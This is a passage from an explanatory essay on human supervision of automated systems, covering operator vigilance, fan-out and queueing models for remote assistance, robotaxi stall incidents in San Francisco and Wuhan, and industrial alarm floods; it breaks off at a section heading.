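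A designer could make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Bainbridge thought this necessary wherever operators must monitor the details, because otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where their reasoning differs. But it does not guarantee a better result. She cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's decisions.

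### Keeping operators active, rotating them or waiting for a request

The most direct way to keep operators in the loop is to leave them some of the work. Endsley and Kiris found that awareness suffered less when the operator kept more control over the decisions. In a simulation of air traffic conflicts, pilots also had better situation awareness when they resolved the conflicts by hand or interactively with the automation than when the automation resolved them alone.

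But it matters which work people keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people controlled a simulated task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. They recovered less well from failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions, but they had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when it had been choosing among the options. So being busy does not guarantee awareness, and dividing the work also involves compromises between normal performance and recovery.

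Operators could also take back a task from time to time. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. This is good evidence for short periods of manual control, although the gain may not last through months of uneventful operation.

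Airports instead use software that inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners see threats more often than passengers carry them. The National Academies review supports this method, since people who practise with frequent signals detect more of them even after signals become rare. Bainbridge warned against inserting fake failures of the automation itself, because operators would stop trusting it. Fake weapons avoid that problem, as they test the screener without making the machine look unreliable.

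Rotation has the clearest support from vigilance research. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in vigilance. In a complex plant, however, each new operator needs time to understand the plant's state. If that takes 15 minutes and operators change every 30, each spends half the turn catching up. Short pauses for the same operator, or an overlap between two, would lose less time.

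Operators do not have to keep a long watch if the machine calls them only when it needs help. The takeover studies support the use of requests, since drivers responded faster to one than when they had to notice the need themselves. But an operator who receives a request still has to work out what is happening, and the method fails if the machine does not detect that it needs help. It therefore works best where the machine can remain safe until the operator responds.

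Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on how much time is available. If the process can safely continue for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. With less time, thoroughly practised responses may give the operator enough time to think, provided that they cover every category of failure. She held that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

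## How many machines one person can supervise

An operator who responds to requests can serve several machines, because most of them need no help at any given moment. In simulations before 2008, one person controlled from 1 to 12 uncrewed aircraft, or up to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how automated the machines were. Robotics researchers wanted to predict this number before a system was built, so in 2003 they proposed a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls below an accepted level.

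### The basic formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below the accepted level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore that level, including working out what is wrong.

Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT. An operator who moves straight from one machine to the next can therefore fit this many machines into one cycle:

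FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. Its fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11, because the operator can help ten other robots before the first one needs attention again.

Eleven robots keep the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would allow the operator only seven robots.

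The fan-out also depends on what performance the company accepts. If it lets a robot stand at a kerb for four minutes before counting this as poor performance, the neglect time rises from 10 minutes to 14 and the fan-out from 11 to 15, although neither the robot nor the operator has improved.

*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula assumes a perfect operator. It assumes that requests never overlap, that the operator is never idle while a machine needs help, and that the operator always turns to the right machine, but in practice machines have to wait for help.

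### Adding the waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell added two kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. If WT is the total of both, the formula becomes:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the delivery robot waits an average of 1.5 minutes each time it needs help, its fan-out falls from 11 to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5.

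To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military and some flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. There were four versions of the display, with three people using each:

- a table of times and targets
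- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Unnoticed problems caused a mean of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When the time spent on the interaction itself is also counted as waiting, unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the total in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

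Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even for people with automatic arming and firing, who handled only exceptions and should have had the least trouble with queues. People who received suggestions did surprisingly badly. They became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to prevent future busy periods, lost track of their aircraft, and did not effectively control even the four they had.

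With three people per display, the exact percentages could easily have been different. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the capacities were calculated, and no one tested whether people could manage the predicted number. The formula also counts waiting as time taken from the operator, which is reasonable when the operator is idle and has missed a problem. But when a machine waits because the operator is helping another, that time is counted twice, because the formula already includes the help as interaction time. Queues also get longer as machines are added, so a wait measured with four aircraft doesn't apply to ten. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit rather than an accurate prediction.

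In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles to collect objects from a building. The building blew up after eight minutes and destroyed any vehicle still inside. People collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more vehicles with six or eight than with four. The scoring treated a lost vehicle as equal to one object. If vehicles are worth much more than the objects they collect, a team of four might be the better choice.

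### Why waits grow faster than workload

Queueing theory gives a better account of how long machines wait. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait for a single operator is:

average wait = average length of a request × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. If requests take one minute, the wait is one minute when the operator is busy half the time, four minutes at 80% and nine minutes at 90%. Each extra machine adds about as much work as the one before, but increases the wait by more.

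At NASA, Saephan and Sadler applied this formula to remotely piloted air taxis in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. In an earlier experiment, 12 licensed pilots had each managed 4 or 12 simulated aircraft flying between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots had to call air traffic controllers at set points, seven times for each northbound flight. The average call took about 14 seconds. Saephan and Sadler used 1,075 of these calls to simulate 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft from 4 to 12.

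| Aircraft per pilot | Time the pilot is busy | Average wait before a call | Longest queue in a session, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the wait nearly ten times as long. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot made calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break, whereas the longest such stretch in an example with four aircraft was 59 seconds.

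Earlier research suggests that operators perform best when they are busy 40% to 70% of the time, since too little work also harms performance. On that basis, each pilot could manage 6 to 10 aircraft. This is probably too many, because the simulation includes only radio calls and allows no time for switching between aircraft. The pilots in the original experiment rated their workload with 12 aircraft near the top of the scale, and errors such as using the wrong call sign were common even with four. However, the estimated waits may be too long, because real calls varied in length much less than the formula assumes. Using the measured variation would cut the estimated wait with 12 aircraft to about 32 seconds.

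### Sharing a pool of operators

Saephan and Sadler modelled a single pilot, but they note that the method extends to several pilots. The extension matters for robotaxis, where any free agent may take the next car's request. A request to such a pool waits only when every agent is busy, whereas if each agent had a fixed group of cars, one could have a queue while another had nothing to do.

The standard formula for several operators shows how large the benefit is. The table assumes that requests arrive at random, take one minute on average, and can go to any operator.

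| Operators in the pool | Average wait if each is busy 70% of the time | Average wait if each is busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 2 | 58 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 10 | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 70 | under 0.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

If a company accepts an average wait of one minute, a lone operator can be busy only half the time, which means supervising five or six robots in the delivery-robot example. A pool of ten operators could meet the same standard while busy 90% of the time. Their own performance would then set the limit, and keeping them busy less than 70% of the time would allow about seven robots each. A large pool therefore nearly eliminates queues under ordinary load, but it doesn't help operators understand any single problem faster.

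It may even mean that operators take longer to understand a problem, because the one who answers has usually not dealt with that machine before. Specialisation, such as Waymo's certification of agents by request type, also reduces the benefit. If 70 agents were split into seven separate groups of ten, the average wait with agents busy 90% of the time would rise from 2.5 seconds to 40 seconds. Certifying agents for several request types would avoid much of that increase.

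All these figures assume that requests arrive independently. They don't apply when a single cause makes many machines ask for help at once.

### Mixed fleets

The fan-out formula applies to identical machines, but the same reasoning works for a mixed fleet. Each machine takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and the fractions must add up to less than 1, or less than 0.7 to stay within the guideline. An ordinary delivery robot from the earlier example takes up 1/11. If a robot on a difficult route needs five minutes of help after every ten minutes of running, it takes up 5/15, or a third. Including that robot leaves time for only seven ordinary ones, so the maximum falls from eleven machines to eight.

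Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator with four different teams of three vehicles. Interactions took 10 seconds on average, but neglect times differed. The share of the operator's time in this table is calculated from those figures and doesn't include switching between vehicles.

| Team | Neglect times in seconds | Share of operator's time | Performance compared with identical aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
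| Three identical aircraft | 60, 60, 60 | 43% | |
| Two aircraft and a surface vessel | 30, 60, 60 | 54% | Worse |
| Two aircraft and a communications relay | 60, 60, 120 | 36% | Similar or better |
| An aircraft, a vessel and a relay | 30, 60, 120 | 47% | Worse |

A mixed team is thus not always harder to supervise, since replacing a demanding machine with an undemanding one frees some time. The most varied team would have done somewhat worse than the identical team even if switching between different vehicles and tasks had no effect, because its vessel needs help so often that the team takes more of the operator's time. This is true even though the average of its neglect times of 30, 60 and 120 seconds is 70 seconds. Nehme and Cummings suggest that switching caused the decline, on the grounds that the two teams had the same average neglect time.

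Nehme and Cummings built a penalty for switching into their simulation, so its results cannot show how large that penalty is in practice. But they cite an experiment with robot teams in which switching took substantial time. In the simulation, an anxious operator who checked each vehicle twice as often as necessary was much busier, and the team generally performed worse.

### Unfamiliar problems and uneven demand

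Unfamiliar problems lower fan-out mainly because they take longer to solve. If every request from the delivery robots took five minutes instead of one, fan-out would fall from 11 to 3.

Even rare problems of this kind have a large effect. Suppose 19 requests in 20 take one minute and the other takes 20 minutes. The average interaction rises to 1.95 minutes, which reduces the fan-out to 6. If the company then gave each operator fewer robots, so that the operator was still busy only 70% of the time, the average wait would still be about 12.5 minutes, because ordinary requests would sometimes be stuck behind a 20-minute one. If every request took one minute, the average wait at the same workload would be just over one minute. A pool of operators shortens these waits a great deal, since the others can keep answering while one works on the hard case.

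A test with familiar faults will overestimate how many machines an operator can supervise, because the cases that training covers least well are also likely to take longest, and a short trial may include none of them.

Demand also varies over time. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, increasing replanning events from 7 to 13 significantly lengthened both kinds of waiting, even though the number of aircraft stayed at four. Saephan and Sadler found that the timing of calls mattered as well as their number. In some of their simulated sessions, a pilot with plenty of free time overall still had long queues because the calls came in clusters. A company that sets staffing by the daily average could have idle operators at night and long waits in the evening rush.

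Even on an ordinary day, the machines are not fully independent, because a robotaxi that blocks another may cause it to request help too. If every ten requests lead to two more on average, and those lead to others at the same rate, the total rises by 25%. Longer waits give each car more time to block others, so a small staffing shortage can lead to more requests.

### Staffing in current fleets

According to Saephan and Sadler, NASA's working group on multi-vehicle operations suggested that workload depends on how many exceptions need a person, not on the number of machines in itself. However, companies mostly publish numbers of machines.

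Waymo's figures for February 2026 show about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This is a staffing ratio rather than a measured fan-out. Waymo did not state how many of the vehicles were on the road at once, and the 70 agents include the team that deals with collisions.

Distance gives a better idea of the workload. The fleet's four million miles a week come to about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If requests took one minute each and agents were busy 70% of the time, the cars would be asking for help about once every eight miles. If agents were busy only 10% of the time, it would be about once every 57 miles. The ratio of 43 to 1 is consistent with both rates, and the companies have declined to publish how often their cars ask for help. Even this rough calculation is impossible for Chinese fleets without the number of operators, as with the 1,975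 robotaxis that Pony AI (2026) reported for the second quarter of the year.

Woowa Brothers, the Seoul company that runs the food delivery platform Baemin, has reported a large increase in the number of robots per operator. Its robot delivery service started in February 2025 with four robots and one operator for every two or three. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reported that the number had passed ten by April 2026, and *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20. The company attributes the increase to operators receiving a specific task when a robot needs help, instead of watching every robot continuously. Interventions per delivery have also fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

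These figures come from a company announcement on 2 December 2026, not from a controlled study. The 99.2% is a share of distance travelled, not of journeys, despite the headline of Lee's article. It is a poor guide to the operator's workload, because a robot that stands still for five minutes while someone works out what to do adds no distance. A delivery could also include several brief interventions and still count as almost entirely autonomous.

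The robots cover about 7,000 kilometres a month. If 20 of them are in service for 14 hours every day, each averages only 0.8 kilometres an hour, so they must stand still for most of that time. An operator with 20 robots may therefore have only a few moving at any moment. The whole fleet is only slightly larger than 20, so the reported ratio could simply reflect how many robots the company has.

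## When the whole fleet needs help at once

A shared pool of agents can serve thousands of cars because the cars usually need help at different times. In a common-cause event such as a power cut, hundreds of cars can send the same request within minutes, and a staff that had plenty of free time a few hours earlier may be far too small.

### An illustrative overload

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. A thousand cars are driving in one city, and on an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour. That makes about 17 requests a minute, which keeps the agents busy 12% of the time.

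Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 200 requests a minute, 60 more than the agents can answer, so a queue forms. But a car standing in the queue sends no new requests. As more cars stop, fewer requests arrive, and the system settles when requests arrive as fast as the agents answer them:

moving cars / 5 = 140, so 700 cars are moving

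If each car needs help after every 2 minutes of driving and the agents release 140 cars a minute, only 280 cars are moving at a time. The other 300 are stopped. Each stop lasts 300/140 minutes, or a little over 2 minutes, although the answer itself takes only 30 seconds.

| Cars in the blackout | Driving time between requests | Moving | Standing | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 minutes | 992 | 8 | 30 seconds |
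| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 700 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 280 | 720 | 5 minutes 9 seconds |
| 2,000 | 5 minutes | 700 | 1,300 | 9 minutes 17 seconds |

The last row has twice as many cars as the second, but no more of them are moving. Once every agent is busy, the number of moving cars depends only on how fast the agents answer and how often the cars request help. With requests every 5 minutes, the limit is 770 cars, of which 700 are moving and 70 are getting an answer. The fan-out formula gives the same limit, at 11 cars per agent. Adding cars beyond that limit only lengthens the queue.

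The queue also builds quickly. If all 1,000 cars start out moving and each needs help every 5 minutes, about 740 are still moving after ten minutes. If each needs help every 2 minutes, about 340 are still moving after five minutes. If a manager takes half an hour to notice the surge, most of the queue will already have formed.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. The most detailed timeline of what happened to the robotaxis is in Waymo's (2026) filing answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of passenger services.

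Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. By the company's account, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. Waymo began calling some cars back at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation that it was safe to proceed rose far above their usual level, and the agents fell behind. Cars waited for a reply, some of them at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, began parking cars or calling them back to its depots, and resumed most of the service the next day.

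Waymo did not explain why the surge came so late. The sun set just before 5 pm that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret.

The city's emergency departments gave their side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Their records describe three occasions on which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

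- At 2:20 pm, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A fire crew on its way to a burning building, reported at 5:32 pm, found another car across the street. A dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53.

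Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Because of the blackout, they were already receiving 40% more emergency calls than usual, the large majority unrelated to robotaxis. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. Firefighters could have used that line to tell the company which car to move first.

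Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned one of Waymo's chief executives and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The San Francisco Standard (2025) raised the possibility that Waymo withdrew its cars because of such requests rather than on its own initiative.

Driverless cars remained on the streets after the suspension. City departments received 42 separate reports of incidents involving them that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 pm, after the service had stopped. Seven reports concerned public transport vehicles stuck behind Waymo cars, one for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true number was much higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything.

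### How many cars stalled

According to the filing, Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" among 829 cars, an average of 1.9 per car. A stoppage event is the regulator's term for a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA's summary of the hearing reports these stops as cars, stating that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The local broadcaster KQED's report, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), gives a similar number of cars. Both figures exceed the size of the whole San Francisco fleet, which was 800 to 1,000 cars according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

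In some ways even the correct figure overstates the problem. It includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those behind another stationary vehicle. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and SFCTA says someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had been at one, they made more than four successful crossings for each stop.

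But a two-minute stop in a side street adds as much to the count as one that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without the durations and locations, nobody outside the company and the regulator can work out how much road the fleet blocked, or for how long.

### Why a cautious check became a hazard

Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grows, a human check at a junction where the traffic lights are out stays about as useful, but the delay it causes depends on how many cars request one at once. In the illustrative example, 100 cars in a blackout would send at most 20 requests a minute, and each car would wait 30 seconds. With 1,000 cars, each would wait more than two minutes, often at a junction where other traffic needs to pass.

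Hiring agents in step with the fleet would not have been enough. At Waymo's staffing ratio of about 43 cars per agent, and with the example's 30-second answers, each agent could handle only 11 cars if each car sent a request every 5 minutes. Agents could therefore keep up only if an outage affected no more than about a quarter of the cars they served. A blackout in one neighbourhood would stay well under that limit, but a blackout across a third of San Francisco, one of Waymo's main markets, might exceed it.

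The answers also become less informative as the requests pile up. The company can learn from the first few dozen that a district has lost power, while the five-hundredth adds only that one more junction is clear. Every car still had to wait until an agent had dealt with its request, so the check kept cars in the road longest when the agents were busiest.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries.

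*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports that the outage involved at least 100 cars. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. He called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

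Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If he is right, no number of agents could have helped, because their advice could not reach the cars. But according to Lu, his car left the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded, so either the connection had returned by then or some form of intervention had been possible all along.

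A few weeks later, the Chinese government responded to the company's failure by suspending new autonomous driving permits nationwide, for all its competitors as well. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could no longer add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to other cities.

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Waymo had prepared for the Independence Day fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where riders could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of any that got stuck, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

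More than 100,000 people came to the show. Reports of stalled Waymo cars reached the centre over two hours before it began at 9:30 pm. Several cars ran out of battery power in the traffic and stayed there for two hours because tow trucks could not reach them. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews reportedly "did not work as designed".

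Waymo was only partly to blame for the July 4th congestion in San Francisco. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a line of stalled Waymo cars that blocked a connecting road in the Presidio, a park with few ways in or out. Uber told the city that at 9 pm two thirds of its own drivers there were moving at 10 mph or less, twice as many as during an air show the previous October. But Uber competes with Waymo, and many more people had driven into the area than the city expected. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymo from the streets during major events, but he too called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

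### What more agents could have fixed

Of these events, only the blackout was mainly a problem of too few agents. Most of the cars waiting in the blackout were able to drive and needed only a "yes" from an agent, so faster answers would have got them moving.

Even so, a larger staff would not have prevented every obstruction that day. The fire crew at the substation met a stationary car at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith also raised the possibility that the cars' software rejected the agents' suggestions. In its filing, Waymo mentions neither problem and attributes the delays to the number of requests. But a deputy chief of the fire department told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters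 reach them.

On 4 July, no agent could recharge a battery from a distance or get a tow truck through a jam. The people in charge of the fleet could have withdrawn cars earlier, while the roads were open and the batteries still had charge. An agent answering one car's question is badly placed to make that decision, which belongs to someone who can see the whole area.

More agents also can't help a car that never sends a request. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times after the fireworks that cars often don't detect that they are in trouble. A short queue of requests can therefore mean either that all is well or that many cars are making errors they haven't detected.

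### An exceptional event or a management failure

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". The city's emergency managers also treated it as extraordinary and advised residents to stay at home. The congestion would have been bad even without robotaxis, and police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions. Waymo argued that its cars had correctly handled the vast majority of traffic lights that had lost power, that it had already identified improvements, and that the regulator did not need to address the event in its new rules.

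Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

Waymo's evidence shows that a single car could usually handle a single junction, which Koopman did not deny. But he has the better case on whether the company should have been ready. Power cuts are common in California, and Waymo knew that its cars sometimes asked for confirmation at dark signals. It could have estimated the total demand by multiplying the expected number of requests per car by the number of cars. An earlier emergency had also given the company warning. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers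 spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

By the end of January, Waymo had an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Creating such an alert requires someone to expect the problem, but no advance in artificial intelligence. The idea comes more easily after a blackout, but a company can look for requests that many cars might send at once before an emergency happens.

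### Telling the cars about the event

Waymo can now also mark a region as having a blackout. Its product director told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Marking the region is probably the most effective remedy for a repeat of the blackout. If each car in the example then requested help every 20 minutes instead of every 5, the 1,000 cars would send about 49 requests a minute and the 70 agents would be busy only 35% of the time.

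This remedy removes the second opinion at junctions that may be crowded with confused drivers. It also lets one person's decision change the behaviour of hundreds of cars, so a mistake in that decision would itself be a common-cause event. An alert that counts questions about traffic lights will not detect a crowd, flood or earthquake that leaves the lights working, and a message to the fleet cannot reach the cars if the network is down.

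### Answering the most urgent requests first

Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith suggested that they might have come from poor methods of sorting, assigning and reassigning requests. In his experience of the industry, such methods can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system that ranks problems by priority.

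Triage can greatly reduce the harm from a queue, even though agents answer no more requests than before. Suppose one in ten requests in the example comes from a car blocking a fire engine, a bus or several other robotaxis. If agents always take these requests first, those cars are stopped for about 30 seconds instead of 2 minutes 9 seconds. The other cars are stopped for only 11 seconds longer.

Knowing which cars are urgent is hard. A car may detect a siren but cannot easily tell that it is holding up a line of thirty cars. Firefighters and dispatchers often can, so their calls should go to staff who are not handling the surge of requests from cars. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first of several Waymo cars in a row doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Operators who answer requests in order of arrival could waste many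 answers on cars that are stuck behind another.

### Keeping staff in reserve

The reserve a company needs depends heavily on how often cars will request help, which it may not know in advance. To avoid a lasting queue in the example, it would need 91 agents, including 21 in reserve, if each car requests help every 5 minutes, and 200 agents, including 130 in reserve, if each does so every 2 minutes. The reserve staff would have to start work within minutes. A company might manage this by training its other staff to answer only the few questions that a blackout or a network fault is likely to produce.

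Waymo's product director told the hearing that the company can add remote assistance as demand rises. KQED reported that the company's incident manager could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. The filing also describes incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but a specialist who coordinates the response does not shorten the queue of cars waiting for help. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, judged the support adequate "for the day-to-day" but inadequate for a disaster.

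### Suspending the service sooner

In the example, a company with 1,000 cars in the blackout could withdraw 230 of them and still have 700 moving. A partial suspension of up to 230 cars doesn't reduce service, and it removes cars that would otherwise have been stopped in the road.

Suspending the service at the first sign of trouble, as Koopman proposes, would have stopped it 55 minutes sooner in December, since by Waymo's account the trouble started at about 5 pm. But the ambulance set out only 14 minutes after such a suspension would have begun, when many of the cars would still have been on the streets. Cars returning to a depot have to cross the same dark junctions and may send agents the same requests. An earlier trigger would have helped more. By 3 pm, Waymo knew that signals were dark and that its own facilities had lost power, and it could have begun withdrawing cars in daylight,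 while the agents still had time to help them.

A company that reacts to every power cut in this way will often strand people needlessly. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from major events might work briefly but could not be a permanent answer, because a cleaner still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. This matters more as people come to depend on the service. A company could strand fewer people by withdrawing cars in stages, starting with empty ones, and setting the queue length at which each stage begins.

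### Planning for the fleet as one system

All of these measures require someone to treat the cars as a single system. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that assume several simultaneous failures, including lost communications, overwhelmed agents and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by robotaxis. San Francisco's departments asked the regulator to require plans that grow with the fleet and exercises where companies and emergency services test them. They also want data on where and for how long cars stop, since city staff cannot otherwise check whether a plan fits their streets.

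For 4 July, Waymo controlled where riders could hail a car and arranged for people to deal with cars that got stuck, but these preparations missed the problem of many cars needing help at once. A plan for the fleet would also have limited how many cars entered an area with few exits, sent each one away before its charge ran low, and placed tow trucks inside the area before the roads filled. Waymo could have taken these steps without predicting which car would stop, or why.

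## Displays for situations nobody foresaw

An operator who faces an unrehearsed state has to work out what is happening from the displays, but designers build most displays around faults they have thought of. An ordinary alarm is the simplest example. An engineer chooses a measurement and sets a limit, and the alarm sounds when the measurement crosses it. This works well for faults with one symptom, but many faults have dozens of symptoms.

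### How one fault sets off many alarms

Suppose the pump that supplies a plant's cooling water stops. Flow and pressure drop below their limits. Minutes later, three machines that need the water overheat, and each sets off a "high" temperature alarm and then a "high-high" one. Protective devices shut the machines down, and the equipment those machines were feeding runs short and sets off its own alarms. All these alarms are correct, but the operator has to work out from them that the pump stopped.

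IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The usual industry benchmark for steady running is one alarm every ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from EEMUA, which publishes the benchmark, warns that the volume of alarms can itself cause failures by overloading the control room. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from the British regulator HSE, identifies the report on the July 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, as the key incident report on the subject. The two operators there faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion,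 one every 2.4 seconds.

Engineers have several ways to reduce alarm floods. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. NIH (2022) explains in a bulletin on building systems that a deadband prevents this by keeping the alarm active until the reading has moved a set distance back inside the limit. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists other methods, such as grouping related alarms and marking the one that came first, hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" is active, and suppressing alarms from equipment that is out of service.

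Ranking alarms by priority helps only if few get the top rank. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives a target of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. With that split, about 14 of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would still have been high priority, more than one a minute.

All these rules depend on which alarms somebody expected to belong together. The first alarm in a group may not point to the cause, because a fast pressure gauge far from the fault can react before a slow thermometer beside it. A rule that hides an alarm as a consequence of one fault will also hide it when a different fault is responsible. Thinning out alarms is well worth doing, but it works best for alarm floods that engineers have analysed in advance.

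### When the alarms stop

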